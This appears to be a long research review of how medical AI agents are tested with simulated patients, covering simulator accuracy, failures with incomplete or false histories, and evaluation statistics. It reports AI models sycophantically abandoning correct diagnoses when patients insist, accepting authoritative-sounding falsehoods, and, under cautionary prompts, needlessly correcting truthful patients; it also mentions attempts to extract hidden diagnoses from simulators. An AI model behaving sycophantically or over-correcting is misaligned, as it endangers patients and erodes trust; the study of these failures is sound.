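
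### Does the patient keep to the case?

The most thorough check of simulated patients' answers is in Kather's *Towards Autonomous Medical Artificial Intelligence Agents*, a study of MIRA, an AI agent that questions patients, orders tests and prescribes treatment through electronic health records. The simulated patients received the same question in two wordings, and a human rater found the two answers consistent in 618 of 622 pairs. Of the original answers that could be compared with the record, 583 of 587 agreed with it.

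The simulated patients did not reveal the diagnosis prematurely in any of 933 conversations. They also withheld it in 880 attempts to extract it, which included pretending to be the head of department and asking for a poem that hinted at the disease. They mentioned earlier tests in 3.3% of conversations, and in 22% of those about pancreatic cancer, though a real patient might well mention an earlier scan too.

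Kather also examined whether the patients gave relevant information too neatly. A physician and a language model each labelled 1,344 patient statements from 80 conversations as relevant to the diagnosis or not. For every disease, fewer than half the statements were relevant, and the relevant ones were generally spread through the conversation. In appendicitis, all the relevant information had come out by the halfway point, whereas in diverticulitis and pancreatitis some came only at the end.

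This is only partly reassuring about oversharing, because the order in which facts emerge depends on MIRA's questions as well as on the patient, and an AI doctor that asks many irrelevant questions will get many irrelevant answers. Kather calls the analysis exploratory and did not compare the simulated patients with real ones.

Reported accuracy is somewhat lower for other simulators, but the percentages can't be ranked because each group counted errors differently. In PatientSim, between 1.9% and 6.1% of statements about facts in the case contradicted those facts, depending on the model, and small models did worst. Shawon and colleagues found that their simulator expressed 96.6% of 8,210 medical concepts correctly.

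A patient can also depart from the case by agreeing with the doctor. *DIPSY* (2026), a test of psychiatric interviews, counts it as an error if the patient confirms a symptom that the doctor suggested but the case doesn't include. It instructs its patients to express uncertainty or say that they haven't noticed the symptom. *MentalHospital* (2026) reports that patients are less likely to disclose things too early or make them up when they retrieve only the memories relevant to each question.

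### Lies on purpose and by accident

Simulated patients sometimes say false things without being instructed to. In VeriSim, their error rate was 24.2% without a check. An AI doctor can't tell these accidental errors from the lies a test intends, and it may lose marks for accepting either.

VeriSim classes deliberate deception as social and cultural noise. At level 3 of this noise, patients at first deny habits such as heavy drinking, and at level 4 they may give false information to hide the truth. Mansouri and colleagues left level 4 out of the main experiment. If they drew the kinds and levels of noise evenly, about one patient in nine had social and cultural noise at level 3. The drop in accuracy therefore comes mostly from patients who were vague, forgetful, anxious or distracting, and is weak evidence of how accuracy changes when patients lie.

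Two features of VeriSim also make lying hard to simulate. The patient's record has no separate entry for drinking, smoking or drug use, so the patient may have no such information to hide. The verifier is supposed to reject any reply that contradicts an earlier one, which would include admitting to drinking after denying it. The design therefore suits incomplete histories better than inconsistent ones.

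When models do lie on instruction, they may exaggerate. *The Average Patient* (2026) compares 17 models with university students who filled in a questionnaire about symptoms after a traumatic event. Some students had been injured, and others were told to fake an injury in return for lower tuition fees. The faking students did not report more severe symptoms overall than the injured ones. But when models that had been playing an injured student were told to fake instead, 15 of the 17 gave higher total scores and chose "extremely" more often. The experiment tested only invented symptoms, so models might be better at hiding facts, such as a medicine the patient takes.

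### What clinicians' ratings of realism measure

Clinicians usually rate simulated patients highly. Four clinicians gave PatientSim an average of 3.89 out of 4 after talking with it, and a physician and a nurse gave VeriSim's patients 4.05 out of 5 for realism. In both studies, the raters knew which character or kinds of noise the patient was supposed to have, so they could judge whether the model followed its instructions more easily than whether a real patient would talk that way.

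Schlager and colleagues asked nine clinicians to rate 540 conversations without telling them where each came from. The clinicians judged 75% of the conversations with Patients With Personality realistic, compared with at most 30% of those with earlier simulators and only 47% of the real visits.

A simulator can't be more realistic than a real patient, so the clinicians must have been judging how well each conversation matched their idea of how patients talk. Real speech often looks strange when transcribed, which could explain part of the gap. The result is still useful for ranking simulators, but the pace at which simulated patients disclose facts is better evidence of realism, because researchers can compare it directly with recordings of real patients.

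### Too many average patients

Simulated patients may each be believable but too alike as a group. *The Average Patient* shows this with questionnaires on depression, anxiety and other conditions. Two real people with the same total score often have different symptoms. One may sleep badly and have lost interest in things, while the other feels worthless and can't concentrate. Real people's symptoms varied 1.5 to 11 times as much as those of simulated patients with the same score.

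On most questionnaires, the models gave their patients moderate levels of nearly every symptom. On a standard depression questionnaire, at most 4.5% of their answers were "not at all", compared with 10 to 15% among real people with similar scores. An AI doctor that assumes every depressed patient sleeps badly would almost never be wrong with these patients.

This sameness probably arises because an instruction such as "you have moderate depression" contains very little information, so the model fills in each symptom at its typical level. Larger models and more detailed characters reduced the sameness but didn't remove it. Giving the model a real person's list of symptoms and asking it only to put them into words restored half to two thirds of the variation in interviews. This supports building patients from individual records, as VeriSim and PatientSim do, though the evidence comes only from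 questionnaires and psychiatric interviews.

*LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) defines a stereotype as sameness combined with bias, meaning systematic errors about a social group. There is less evidence of bias than of sameness in simulated patients. *Enhancing Patient-Centric Communication* (2025), which used hospital discharge instructions as its test case, found that models represented women and less educated patients less well than others.

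If simulators portray less educated patients inaccurately, results about those patients are doubtful. The antidepressant program that Shawon and colleagues tested did worst with simulated patients of limited health literacy, but those patients' language was a model's imitation of how such people talk. Raters also agreed less about the patients' health literacy than about whether they were cooperative, distracted or hostile.

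### Medical students with human and AI patients

Yanagita (2026) compared patients played by GPT-4o with patients played by physicians in a randomised trial at Chiba University Hospital in Japan. Each of 48 medical students interviewed a case of depression and a case of appendicitis, both by text with GPT-4o and in person with a physician. The students used the two formats in random order, at least three days apart.

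Two specialists gave the students higher marks with the human patient, an average of 23.9 compared with 22.7 with the AI patient, a difference of about 0.7 of a standard deviation. Scores for history-taking were also higher with the human patient. The students were about equally satisfied with both patients and felt about the same rapport with each, but they said they took the history more actively with the AI patient.

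The trial can't show that GPT-4o was a worse patient, because the students typed to GPT-4o but met the human in person. They also got feedback after each interview with the human but only after both interviews with GPT-4o, so feedback on one interview with the human could help them in the next. The results do show that a candidate's score can depend on how the patient is presented, even when the disease is the same.

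The gap might be smaller for AI doctors, since they normally communicate by text with both actors and simulators. AMIE's rerun can't show whether it is, because both the patient and the marker changed.

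## How models fail when the history is incomplete or false

Experiments with unreliable histories have found four main failures: models make decisions with too little information, pass over contradictions, base their reasoning on false details, and drop a correct diagnosis because the patient insists on another. The most recent models in these experiments are Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, and many of the others are much older. None of the experiments included GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, which Deng and colleagues tested on how well they question patients.

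### Deciding on too little information

Headache suits tests of incomplete histories because doctors diagnose it almost entirely from what the patient says. In *Medical errors in large language models revealed using 1,000 synthetic clinical transcripts*, Auger and Scott (2026) created 1,000 simulated patients covering 33 causes of headache or facial pain, from migraine to meningitis. A simulated doctor asked questions from a fixed script. A language model wrote the patients' answers and made some patients terse, forgetful or guarded.

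The researchers varied how much of the script the doctor covered, from all 40 listed clinical features in the fullest transcripts to only eight in the sparsest. Every transcript ended with a statement that the neurological examination was normal. GPT-5.2 and the smaller GPT-5-mini then read each transcript, listed possible diagnoses, and answered questions about tests, medicines and follow-up.

With complete transcripts, GPT-5.2 included the right diagnosis in its list for 97.5% of patients and GPT-5-mini for 84.9%. With the sparsest transcripts, both still recognised every ordinary migraine, but they listed meningitis and subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain) at most half the time. GPT-5.2 listed an average of 5.3 diagnoses however much information was missing, whereas a cautious doctor would consider more possibilities when they knew less.

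The models' follow-up advice was more dangerous when they had less of the history. For patients with one of seven conditions that threaten life or sight, Auger and Scott counted advice as unsafe if the model chose self-care or a routine appointment in one to six months. With complete histories, GPT-5.2 gave unsafe advice to 7.0% of these patients and GPT-5-mini to 9.3%. With a fifth of the history, these rates rose to 42.9% and 54.8%. Each rate is based on only about 40 patients, but chance is very unlikely to explain such large increases.

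Another of the study's headline figures is weaker. The abstract says that the models discouraged a lumbar puncture in 100% of subarachnoid haemorrhage cases, but this applies only to transcripts with 40% of the history or less. In a lumbar puncture, a doctor takes fluid from the lower back, and blood in the fluid can reveal the bleed. Among the patients who clearly needed the procedure, GPT-5.2 advised against it for 12.5% and GPT-5-mini for 18.8%. These percentages fit two and three patients out of 16. If they cover every level of completeness, the 100% describes two or three people.

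The models also couldn't ask questions, because they were reading a finished transcript. When asked about a test, they could answer that the information was insufficient, which GPT-5.2 did in 5.2% of its decisions with complete transcripts and 13.8% with the sparsest. The question about follow-up had no such option, but the choices included "urgent" and "immediate", which are the safe ones when a doctor can't rule out an emergency. The experiment therefore shows that the models were not cautious enough with the information they had, but it doesn't show whether they would have asked for more in a conversation.

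Auger and Scott suggest that the models treat a symptom nobody mentioned as a symptom the patient doesn't have. A headache that reaches full strength within seconds suggests a bleed, but if the transcript doesn't describe how the headache began, the model may settle on a common, harmless cause. The researchers did not test this explanation. They could compare a transcript in which nobody asks about the onset with one in which the patient says that the pain built up slowly. If the model gave the same advice for both, it would be treating an unmentioned sudden onset as absent. The normal examination may also have contributed, because it is reassuring and makes up more of the evidence when the history is short.

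A more cautious model might send more people with migraine to hospital unnecessarily. These results don't show how many, because the figures for unsafe follow-up cover only emergencies. The study also reports that GPT-5.2 gave unsafe advice to 23.5% of the women with emergencies and 7.3% of the men. That comparison did not adjust for the diagnosis or for how much of the history was missing, so differences between the two groups of patients could explain part of the gap.

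Some evidence suggests that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service for consumers, has the same problem. *MTDiag* (2026) cites a test in which the service recommended care that was not urgent enough in up to 52% of emergencies. Its recommendations also changed when patients played down their symptoms.

Letting a model ask questions doesn't solve the problem. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) turned exam cases into conversations, as CRAFT-MD had done, and the accuracy of fifteen models fell by about 13 to 39 percentage points. The models' questions became more relevant in longer conversations, but accuracy usually stopped rising after 6 to 12 turns.

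### Passing over contradictions and impossible numbers

The parent who mentioned millet porridge and then denied giving the baby any new foods comes from CPB-Bench, the benchmark Li and colleagues built from real and role-played consultations in English and Chinese. It contains 692 dialogues in which a patient or parent contradicts themselves, makes a false medical claim, proposes a diagnosis or resists the recommended care. Each dialogue stops after the difficult statement, and the model being tested writes the doctor's next reply. A reply to a contradiction fails if it relies on the conflicting information without resolving the contradiction.

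| Patient's behaviour | Dialogues | Failures by all 11 models | Failure rate | Failures by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 91 | 100 | 10.0% | 2 |
| False medical claim | 65 | 25 | 3.5% | 0 |
| Self-diagnosis | 275 | 40 | 1.3% | 0 |
| Resisting care | 261 | 24 | 0.8% | 0 |

Models often responded to a contradiction by picking one of the two statements and continuing. The model's age and size made a large difference. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, produced 68 of the 189 failures, GPT-4 produced 22, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced ten and GPT-5 produced two. These numbers may be too low, because GPT-4o screened the replies and people checked only the ones it flagged.

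A model that missed the problem almost never corrected itself later. Li and colleagues continued all 189 failed conversations with a simulated patient, and the models corrected the mistake in only four.

The researchers then edited real conversations about babies to create more contradictions. In some, the parent first implied that the baby was well and then described a symptom. In others, the parent did the reverse. A tendency to favour the latest statement may explain some of the models' failures, but not all of them. When the symptom came second, models treated it as real in 175 of their 247 failures. But when the parent ended by implying that the baby was well, models accepted this in only 63 of 250 failures. In 80 they treated the symptom as real, and in 88 they ignored the contradiction. Models may also favour the more worrying statement. This is usually the safer mistake, though it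 could lead to needless treatment.

In another test, the researchers inserted 50 abnormal measurements into conversations, such as a blood sugar of 800 that a patient described as under control. GPT-4 failed to deal with 31 of them and falsely reassured the patient in 16 of those cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed on nine and Gemini 2.5 Flash on two. Five of the values were physically impossible. GPT-4 missed all five, and Claude and Gemini missed none.

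Li and colleagues think that models read clinical numbers badly and tend to go along with a confident patient, but they did not test these explanations separately. Reasoning before answering seems to help with numbers. Qwen3-32B failed on 19 of the 50 values without reasoning and on four with it. On the 91 natural contradictions, however, it failed three times without reasoning and eight times with it. These counts are small, but they provide no evidence that reasoning helps a model notice that two statements conflict.

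### Accepting a false detail

A false statement may contradict nothing else in the conversation, so the model has to recognise it from medical knowledge. Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a hospital and medical school in New York, tested whether models do this. According to the University of Nebraska Medical Center, they gave 20 models 3.4 million prompts containing invented medical information, in hospital discharge notes, simulated cases and social media posts. HLTH's *Mount Sinai Study* (2026) puts the totals at nine models and over a million prompts. It also reports that the researchers added one false recommendation to each real discharge note, such as advice for a patient with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk. The models frequently repeated such advice when it appeared in realistic clinical notes. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* reports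 that larger models tended to do better, with exceptions.

In the discharge notes, the falsehood was in a medical document instead of a patient's account. Doctors use such documents to check what patients say. If the man with angina lies about never having taken sildenafil and an old letter contains the same false statement, a model that accepts any professional-looking text would treat the letter as evidence that he is telling the truth.

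Official wording also made falsehoods more effective in *Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* (2026). Across 11 model configurations, average accuracy on multiple-choice medical questions fell from 71.1% to 38.0% when misleading information was added. False information misled the models 51.5% of the time overall, but the rate was 69.5% for falsehoods that appealed to an authority and 64.1% for invented exceptions to a medical rule. A model can't ask where a claim came from in a multiple-choice test, so the drop might be smaller in a conversation.

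Patients can also build a false belief into a question without stating it. For example, a woman whose cancer is treatable might ask how to make her last months comfortable. An answer that only discusses comfort could be accurate and kind but still leave her believing that she can't be treated. *Cancer-Myth* contains 585 cancer questions with false assumptions, and no model tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, corrected more than 43% of them. The creators wrote the questions to expose this weakness, so models probably do better on ordinary questions. Three cancer specialists read models' answers to real patients' questions and found that the answers were generally accurate but often left false assumptions uncorrected.

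A plausible explanation for all three results is that models accept what they are told as true and try to give a helpful answer based on it. The stronger effect of official wording suggests that they also judge a claim partly by how it sounds. These comparisons do not show what happens inside a model, and other differences between the kinds of falsehood could have affected the results.

### Missing facts compared with invented ones

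*MedDialBench* (Luo, Jiang and Wu, 2026) is the most useful comparison of different kinds of unreliable patient. It used 85 cases from a set based on OSCEs and changed only the patient's behaviour. Claude Opus 4.5 played the patients, following a script written for each case. Five models played the doctor: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus. Each could take up to 20 turns before giving a diagnosis, but had no test results or records.

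| Patient's behaviour | Average accuracy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 78.8% | |
| Vague | 79.5% | +0.7 |
| Occasionally contradictory | 75.8% | −3.1 |
| Withholds facts | 68.9% | −9.9 |
| Firmly denies findings | 68.5% | −10.3 |
| Invents or distorts symptoms | 56.5% | −22.4 |

Inventing or distorting symptoms was the only patient behaviour that significantly reduced the accuracy of all five models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most accurate model with cooperative patients, fell from 90.6% to 60.0%, below GPT-5.4 at 63.5%. Vagueness did not reduce accuracy on average. Luo's vague patients gave about as much information as cooperative ones, though less clearly. However, VeriSim's mixtures of vagueness, forgetfulness and other noise had lowered older models' accuracy by at least 15 points.

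Luo and colleagues measured the share of relevant facts each model obtained, which gives some evidence about why accuracy fell. When patients withheld information, that share fell by about 8 percentage points. When patients invented symptoms, it fell by only 6 points, but accuracy fell more than twice as much as it did with withholding. The models usually had most of the true facts in these cases but diagnosed a different disease because of the false ones.

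The researchers conclude that better questioning can recover withheld facts but can't make up for invented ones. One of their cases suggests that this is too strong. The patient had neuroleptic malignant syndrome, a dangerous reaction to antipsychotic drugs that causes fever, stiff muscles and confusion. As scripted, the simulated patient also falsely reported a pounding headache and a sore neck, and four of the five models diagnosed meningitis. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about medicines, learned that the patient took the antipsychotic haloperidol, and made the correct diagnosis. Its question didn't expose the invented symptoms, but it uncovered a true fact that pointed to the right diagnosis.

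Some of the other mistakes were reasonable. In a case of harmless vertigo brought on by moving the head, the script for a patient who invents symptoms could include slurred speech and blurred vision, which suggest a temporary loss of blood flow to the brain. A doctor should take those symptoms seriously. No human doctors took the test for comparison. The category also includes some scripts in which the patient changes their story, for example by denying that they had vomited and later admitting it, which a doctor could notice from the conversation alone.

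In the vertigo case, all five models made the correct diagnosis when the patient only distorted facts or only withheld them, but four got it wrong when the patient did both. The withheld facts, such as how briefly the dizziness lasted, were the ones that would have corrected the false story. Across all 85 cases, accuracy averaged 40.2% when patients did both, compared with about 49% if each behaviour had reduced accuracy by its usual proportion. Combinations that didn't involve invention showed no such extra loss.

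### Giving in to the patient's own diagnosis

A patient's wrong guess about their diagnosis can mislead a model. In *Language models are susceptible to incorrect patient self-diagnosis in medical applications*, Ziaei and Schmidgall (2023) added patients' mistaken self-diagnoses to medical exam questions, and accuracy dropped dramatically. The tendency to agree with a user at the expense of the truth is called sycophancy.

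Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues ran a stricter test in October 2026 with nine models and 1,391 cases (*The Patient Is Always Right?*, 2026). Each model read the whole case and ranked five possible diagnoses. A patient simulator then said three times that the patient had something else, without adding any new symptoms. If a model changed its answer, it couldn't have been responding to new medical evidence.

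The wrong belief could be a disease similar to the correct one, an unrelated disease, a problem with an unrelated organ, or an invented disease such as "Avernex syndrome". When the belief was a similar disease, the models made it their leading diagnosis in 32.1% of conversations. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 10.7% and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7%. The models differed more on invented diseases. Google's older Gemma-3-27B adopted them in 50.0% of conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 2.8%, while Claude Sonnet 5 never did.

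Patients who said that their case was rare and that doctors had always dismissed them persuaded the models 43.0% of the time, more often than patients who cited websites or other AI systems. This result is uncomfortable because people with rare diseases often do have to insist before anyone believes them.

Manoranjan and colleagues also ran controls in which the patient either asked a neutral follow-up question or expressed mild doubt without suggesting any diagnosis. Doubt alone made the models change their leading diagnosis in 65.0% of conversations on average, while the neutral question usually had this effect in far fewer. For most models, an objection was enough to change the diagnosis, even when the patient offered no alternative. The experiment doesn't show why, but earlier research cited in the paper suggests that training is a cause, because models learn from people's preferences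 and people prefer answers that agree with them.

The loss of accuracy is a better measure of harm than how often models change their answers, because some of the cases are very hard and a model whose first diagnosis was wrong might do well to reconsider. On the easier cases, taken from MedQA, the models' accuracy fell by 11 to 32 percentage points after the patient insisted on a similar disease. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna each lost about 12 points. The researchers had turned off the models' reasoning modes, so the same models might keep their first diagnosis more often with reasoning on.

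In CPB-Bench, by contrast, models mishandled only 1.3% of self-diagnoses. Its patients came from real or role-played consultations, and the model had to write only one reply, whereas the patient in Manoranjan's test rejected the model's answer three times. Together, these results suggest that models have much more trouble when a patient keeps rejecting their answer than when a patient only offers a self-diagnosis.

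Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, found further evidence that timing matters. In 1.2 million trials, they asked five open-weight models 500 general medical questions and varied how the user presented a false claim. The models gave in 2.5% of the time when the claim was part of the original question, and 7.0% when the user raised it after the model had answered correctly. An earlier study, SycEval, found the opposite order, so the effect of timing may depend on the models or on how researchers count failures. In Ping's follow-up challenges, the odds of giving in were 2.6 times as high when the user claimed to be a physician as when the user was a layperson.

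Users who challenged a correct answer without any support changed the model's answer 8.7% of the time, but surprisingly, those who cited several fabricated sources did so only 5.7% of the time. A possible explanation is that, in their written reasoning, models examined the fake sources more closely when these came after an answer, while models that re-examined their own answer were more likely to abandon it. This is a correlation, since Ping and colleagues did not test whether models would keep their answers if prevented from re-examining them.

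### Remedies and their cost to truthful patients

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to be more careful. Li and colleagues tried four such instructions on all 11 models in CPB-Bench: to reason step by step; to avoid the four kinds of failure, which the prompt listed; to assess the patient's statement for problems before replying; and to draft a reply and then review it.

They also tried the instructions on 352 ordinary dialogues in which the patient said nothing contradictory, false or otherwise difficult. If the model corrected the patient in one of these dialogues, that counted as a needless correction. Each cell of the table gives the number of difficult statements the model mishandled, followed by the number of needless corrections it made.

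| Mishandled / needless corrections | All 11 models | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra instruction | 252 / 21 | 14 / 0 | 3 / 1 |
| Reason step by step | 299 / 51 | 18 / 4 | 5 / 3 |
| Avoid the four listed failures | 66 / 456 | 5 / 23 | 1 / 6 |
| Assess the statement first | 102 / 343 | 8 / 17 | 11 / 8 |
| Review the draft | 212 / 128 | 13 / 11 | 6 / 2 |

The list of failures prevented the most failures, but it also led the models to correct patients far too often. If one patient statement in ten is difficult in one of these ways, the list would prevent two or three failures per 1,000 statements and cause about 100 needless corrections, or roughly 40 for each failure prevented. The ratio is about the same for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, although both make fewer mistakes of either kind. Reasoning step by step increased both kinds of mistake overall.

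GPT-4o did all the marking for this comparison, and its marks matched human judgement only 78% of the time in a check. The differences of two or three cases for GPT-5 could easily be marking errors, but the increase from 21 needless corrections to 456 is much harder to explain that way. The count also doesn't distinguish harmful corrections from trivial ones. Failing to question a blood sugar of 800 could kill a patient. A needless correction may only be annoying, but if an AI system keeps correcting patients who are telling the truth, they may stop giving it information.

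Ping and colleagues put the verified answer into the models' instructions, which is roughly what a system does when it looks up a guideline. The rate at which models abandoned a correct reply when a user challenged it fell only slightly, from 7.8% to 6.3%. The failure rate for false claims in the original question fell more, from 3.7% to 1.3%.

Extra medical training made little difference to the models in VeriSim, but it did make one model less likely to change its diagnosis when patients insisted on another. MedGemma-27B is a version of Gemma-3-27B that Google trained further on medical material. When the patient insisted on a similar disease, MedGemma changed its leading diagnosis in 48.3% of conversations, compared with 79.2% for Gemma. Its accuracy also fell less, by 17 points compared with 32. MedGemma still accepted an invented disease in about a quarter of conversations. Too much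 resistance is also a risk, because a model that never changed its diagnosis would disregard even the patient who had correctly suspected meningitis.

Luo and colleagues argue that a model needs outside evidence, such as records, examinations and laboratory tests, to handle invented symptoms. They did not test whether such evidence helps, and the Mount Sinai results suggest that a model would also have to identify when records are unreliable.

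## What a result on these tests can establish

An AI system may score lower on hard scenarios because the added difficulty misled it, but the drop could also be due to chance or to marking that penalised a sensible plan. Doctors might have done just as badly on the same scenarios. A system that struggles with difficult simulated patients may also behave differently in a clinic.

### Did the added difficulty matter?

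To measure how much a difficulty, such as an unreliable history, affects an AI system, testers need doctors' scores on the same scenarios. They subtract the doctors' drop in score between the base and hard scenarios from the system's drop. If the system loses 14 points and the doctors lose 4, the difficulty lowered the system's score by 10 points more than the doctors'. If both lose 14, the hard scenarios may be harder for everyone.

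Suppose a system and a group of doctors each attempt 50 base and 50 hard scenarios, the same numbers as in the AMIE trial, and a panel judges whether each plan is safe.

| Safe plans | Base | Hard | Change in points | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 94% | 80% | −14 | ±13 |
| Doctors | 80% | 66% | −14 | ±17 |
| System's change minus doctors' change | | | 0 | ±21 |

The system's score probably did fall, since the plausible range for the drop is 1 to 27 points. But the comparison with the doctors shows very little, because the difficulty could have lowered the system's score by up to 21 points more than the doctors', or up to 21 points less.

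The margins come from the standard formula for the variance of a score, *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, where *p* is the score and *n* is the number of scenarios. For the system, the variance is 0.94 × 0.06 / 50 = 0.0011 on the base scenarios and 0.80 × 0.20 / 50 = 0.0032 on the hard ones, for a total of 0.0043. The margin is 1.96 times the square root of that total, or 13 points. Comparing the system with the doctors also adds the doctors' two variances (0.0032 and 0.0045), which widens the margin to 21 points. The calculation treats all the results as independent, and it is only approximate for a score as close to 100% as 94%.

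Equal falls in points can also hide how much the added difficulty contributes to each group's failures. In the example, the system's unsafe plans rise from 3 to 10 and the doctors' from 10 to 17. Both increases put seven more patients in 50 at risk, so points are the right measure for a clinic that wants to know how much harm to expect. But the added difficulty accounts for 7 of the system's 10 failures on hard scenarios and only 7 of the doctors' 17, which matters to someone trying to improve the system.

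The published AMIE results don't separate base from hard scenarios, but the totals limit how much lower AMIE's score could have been on the hard ones. At the first visit, the specialists judged five of AMIE's 100 plans inappropriate overall. If all five came from hard scenarios, AMIE's score fell by 10 points, from 100% on base scenarios to 90% on hard ones. The same reasoning gives a maximum drop of 8 points at the second visit and 4 at the third. The doctors had 28 inappropriate plans at the first visit, so their score could have fallen by as much as 56 points or not at all.

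AMIE may have coped well with the difficulties, or the difficulties may have been mild. An overall rating may also be too coarse to reflect a missed medicine. For the treatment rating at the first visit, where AMIE had 13 failures, the limit is 26 points, so that result rules out much less.

### What would make the comparison more precise

Comparing the system and the doctor case by case on the same scenario narrows the margin if both tend to do badly on the same cases. In their replies to *Nature*'s referees, Palepu and colleagues gave the counts needed to check how much this helped in the AMIE trial. The margins below are calculated from those counts.

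| Appropriate plans, out of 100 | Both | Only AMIE | Only the doctor | Neither | Margin on AMIE's lead, unpaired | Margin, paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall plan, visit 1 | 70 | 25 | 2 | 3 | ±9.8 | ±9.1 |
| Treatment, visit 2 | 60 | 30 | 2 | 8 | ±11.2 | ±9.6 |

Pairing helped about as much as adding 15% more scenarios for the overall plan, and about 35% more for treatment. A similar overlap in the invented example would reduce the 21-point margin to 18 to 20 points. Matching each hard scenario with a base scenario on the same condition could also help, but probably less, because the two patients in an AMIE pair present differently. Versions of a single patient, like those of the woman with the supermarket tablets, should work better.

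Running the AI system several times on each scenario averages out variation between runs, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from which scenarios were written. If each source accounts for half of the variance in the system's scores, ten runs per scenario would cut the margin of error on the fall in the system's score from 13 points to about 10. The margin on the comparison with the doctors would shrink only from 21 points to 20, because most of that uncertainty comes from the doctors' scores. Even perfect knowledge of the system's scores would leave a margin of 17 points. Patient simulators make extra AI runs cheap but don't lower the cost of doctors' time.

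Testing both sides on more scenarios would narrow the margin of error most. With 200 scenarios of each kind, the margin would halve to about 11 points, but reaching 5 points would take more than 900 of each kind. The true margin may be wider because the same doctor can handle several scenarios. In the AMIE trial, 21 doctors shared 100 scenarios, so one careless doctor could spoil about five results.

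Testers should also choose their main measure in advance. Palepu and colleagues compared AMIE with the doctors on 15 measures at each of three visits and adjusted their P values for the 45 tests. Anyone who compared base and hard scenarios on all 45 without this adjustment would expect about two significant differences by chance.

Their counts also explain the two P values in the article that can't be right. A software fault produced the tiny P value for follow-up at the second visit. For treatments that follow guidelines at the first visit, the doctors scored 78%, not 87%, and the P value fits the lower score.

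### Did the system ask badly or reason badly?

Suppose an AI system prescribes a nitrate spray to the man who takes sildenafil. It may never have asked about such medicines, or it may have asked and got a false answer. Perhaps he mentioned "the blue pills" and the system didn't understand him. Or it may have known about the sildenafil but failed to consider its interaction with the spray. These failures need different remedies, but the final prescription alone doesn't show which one occurred.

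Testers can narrow down the cause by giving the system the same cases in three forms. The numbers here are invented.

| What the system works from | Safe plans out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Every relevant fact, in writing | 90 |
| A written summary of the facts it elicited | 65 |
| Its own full conversation | 60 |

The ten failures that occur even when the system is given every fact come from gaps in knowledge or reasoning. Another 25 appear when the system has only the facts it gathered itself, and five more when those facts are scattered through a conversation. So this system mainly needs to ask better questions. GPT-4's results in CRAFT-MD had the same pattern.

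The written version must also contain ordinary, irrelevant facts. If sildenafil is one of only four facts on the page, its presence is a hint, and the 90 is too high. A missing fact doesn't always reflect poor questioning, because some patients won't tell anyone. A fairer comparison would use the facts that a skilled interviewer gets from the same patient. Ravenda and colleagues did something similar when they gave GPT-6 Luna a better interviewer's transcripts.

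Cases in which the patient makes a false statement need a further version of the test. A tester can give the system the true facts alone, or the true facts together with the patient's false denial and the pharmacy record that contradicts it. If the system does well with the first and badly with the second, it has trouble weighing evidence, as the models that Luo and colleagues tested often seemed to.

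A system can also misread a fact that the patient mentions. The simulator that Shawon and colleagues built can detect this error because hidden tags link the patient's words to numbered entries in the record. The researchers remove the tags before the antidepressant program receives the reply, then check whether the program identified the right entry. This lets them distinguish facts the patient never mentioned from facts the program misread, which they couldn't do by scoring only the recommended drug.

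Testers can also change one part of a system at a time. In the AMIE rerun with simulated patients, Saab and colleagues found that plain Gemini 1.5 Flash elicited the family history acceptably in 64% of visits. Adding reasoning steps before each reply raised this to 83%, while adding the management agent without those steps left it at 62%. The weakness seems to have been in choosing what to ask, which the management agent's better planning didn't fix. An AI model did the marking, so small differences in these scores mean little.

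The AMIE researchers also tested the management agent by itself, giving it full case descriptions from the 20 practice scenarios with no conversation. But the trial used different scenarios and human raters, so comparing the two sets of results can't show how many good plans AMIE lost by asking too little. Running the management agent on full descriptions of the trial's 100 scenarios, with the same specialists rating the plans, would have measured that loss.

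Ratings of separate skills give a rougher indication. *MentalHospital* compared 12 language models with eight human experts and 14 trainees in simulated psychiatric interviews. The best models scored higher than the experts for diagnostic rigour (3.14 against 2.54) and appropriateness of treatment (3.48 against 2.96), but lower for professional interviewing (3.72 against 4.25). This suggests that, relative to the experts, the models were weaker at questioning patients than at diagnosing them or choosing treatment.

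The models did less well on the study's objective measures. On five of these, the experts beat Baichuan-M2, the strongest model built for medicine, by an average of 37 percentage points, and the trainees beat it by 27. A model can evidently write a plan that impresses a rater and still do badly on measures that depend less on judgement.

### Was the marking fair?

Penalizing a medical AI for missing a fact is fair only if doctors could have found it. Having a few doctors try the case first is a weak check. If five doctors try and none finds the fact, the share of all doctors who would find it could still be as high as 45%. If 20 try and none finds it, the upper limit drops to 14%.

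A mark scheme can also penalise a good plan that its writers didn't think of. Saab and colleagues warn that the guidelines listed for each AMIE scenario are only one valid set. On the practice scenarios, an AI marker rated the management agent's plans higher when the agent searched for guidelines itself than when it received only the listed ones. A score for naming the listed guidelines would have penalised those searches.

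On one measure, the specialists in the trial judged whether a plan avoided conflict with the guidelines or justified any conflict. The figures that Palepu and colleagues gave the referees show how much the choice of measure matters.

| AMIE / doctors | Visit 1 | Visit 2 | Visit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatments follow the guidelines | 91% / 78% | 93% / 75% | 97% / 79% |
| No conflict with guidelines, or a justified one | 88% / 81% | 86% / 82% | 85% / 83% |

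AMIE's lead is significant at every visit in the first row and at none in the second. Part of its advantage may have come from following guidelines closely rather than from choosing better care, although the measures also differ in other ways, since one covers only treatment. This matters most for patients with several diseases, because their doctors may need to depart from the guideline for one of those diseases.

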